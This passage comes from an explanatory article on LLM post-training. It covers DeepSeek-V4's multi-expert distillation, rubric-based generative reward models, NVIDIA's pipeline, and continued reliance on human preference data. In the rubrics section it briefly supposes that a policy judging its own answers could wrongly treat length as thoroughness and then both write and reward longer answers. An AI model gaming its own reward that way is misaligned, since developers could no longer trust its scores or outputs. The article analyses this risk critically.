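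*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further. DeepSeek dropped the mixed reinforcement learning stage that it had used for the previous version and distilled more than ten experts into one model. Each expert first had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with prompts and rewards for its own domain. DeepSeek also trained separate experts for different amounts of reasoning, so the division is not purely by subject. The student minimizes

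loss = w₁ · KL(student ‖ expert 1) + w₂ · KL(student ‖ expert 2) + …,

where each weight w reflects the importance of that expert.

NVIDIA compares the probabilities only for the token that the student actually wrote. DeepSeek compares them for every token in the vocabulary, which takes much more computing power, because it considers the single-token estimate noisy and prone to unstable training. NVIDIA's runs did converge, though it found that the learning rate had to start low.

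According to *DeepSeek-V4*, distillation avoids the performance losses that often come from averaging experts' weights or training on all the domains at once, but the description of the method includes no comparison to support this. Themis offers some indirect support for the claim about averaging, since merging five specialist reward models worked much worse than training one on all their data. That result also suggests that splitting the data may itself hurt performance.

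### Rubrics

For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek replaced the ordinary reward model in V4 with rubric-based training data and a generative reward model that scores the answers. A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer, which a judge applies one by one. The policy itself is the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. *DeepSeek-V4* claims that this makes the scores very robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations.

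If that is right, it would greatly ease the shortage of preference data. The claim is hard to assess because the description of the method includes neither a comparison with an ordinary reward model nor the number of annotations. A model that grades its own work is also a concern, because if it wrongly treats longer answers as more thorough, it will both write and reward them. Nguyen and colleagues raised a similar concern about reward models built on the same base model as the policy.

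Rubrics also require people to choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts. Suppose a rubric for a letter of complaint to a landlord has four equally weighted criteria: describing the problem, asking for a repair, setting a deadline and staying polite. A stiff letter that meets all four scores 1, while a far more persuasive one that lacks only a deadline scores 0.75, even if most tenants would rather send it. It loses that much because somebody decided that a deadline matters as much as describing the problem. ENCORE's results suggest that the weights alone can make a clear difference.

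People may also prefer an answer for reasons they did not think to write down. HelpSteer2's annotators, for example, often preferred one of two answers that had the same helpfulness rating. A more detailed rubric might capture some of those differences, but a developer would have to collect comparisons to learn which criteria were missing.

The judge then has to apply the criteria as people would. In tests by Liu and colleagues, AI judges working alone often disagreed with human-verified labels, especially on subjective pairs. A developer therefore needs human labels to check the judge, even if the judge scores everything else. Checking the judge takes far fewer labels than training a reward model from scratch, which is probably the main advantage of rubrics.

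### Where preference data still matter

NVIDIA's 2026 pipeline still has an RLHF stage for general conversation and creative writing. The data for this stage come from HelpSteer3, from a commercially usable part of Arena's 140,000 votes, and from a synthetic safety set. NVIDIA trained the generative reward model using the HelpSteer3 method. So although the pipeline has strong results in contest programming, it still depends on public human datasets for the things a program cannot check.

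Preferences are also needed for code, because tests don't measure qualities such as readability. The general reward model covers these only partly at best. Themis has separate criteria for readability and security, but the published pipelines from DeepSeek and NVIDIA do not describe a comparable reward.

Whether safety needs its own reward model is less settled. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with one, as Llama 2 was. NVIDIA's first pipeline left harmlessness to the general reward model, which scored 93.9 on RewardBench's safety pairs even though HelpSteer3 had excluded requests for unsafe content. Much of that ability probably came from the Qwen chat model it was built on. Neither DeepSeek nor NVIDIA reports training the same policy with and without a separate safety reward, so the choice between the two approaches rests on older evidence from Llama 2 and Safe RLHF.

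### The closed laboratories

Outsiders don't know how many reward models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use to train their current models, which domains have their own, or how much of the labelling people still do. The labs' spending on expert annotators suggests that human judgement enters their training somewhere, but experts can write rubrics, tests or model answers as well as compare responses.

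Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the DeepSeek-R1 paper for *Nature*, welcomed its publication as a precedent. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, he says that without a norm of sharing most of the process, it is very hard to tell whether such systems pose risks. Reward models present a similar problem, since a closed laboratory may well have run the missing comparison between specialist rewards and one general model trained on the same data without anyone outside knowing the result.
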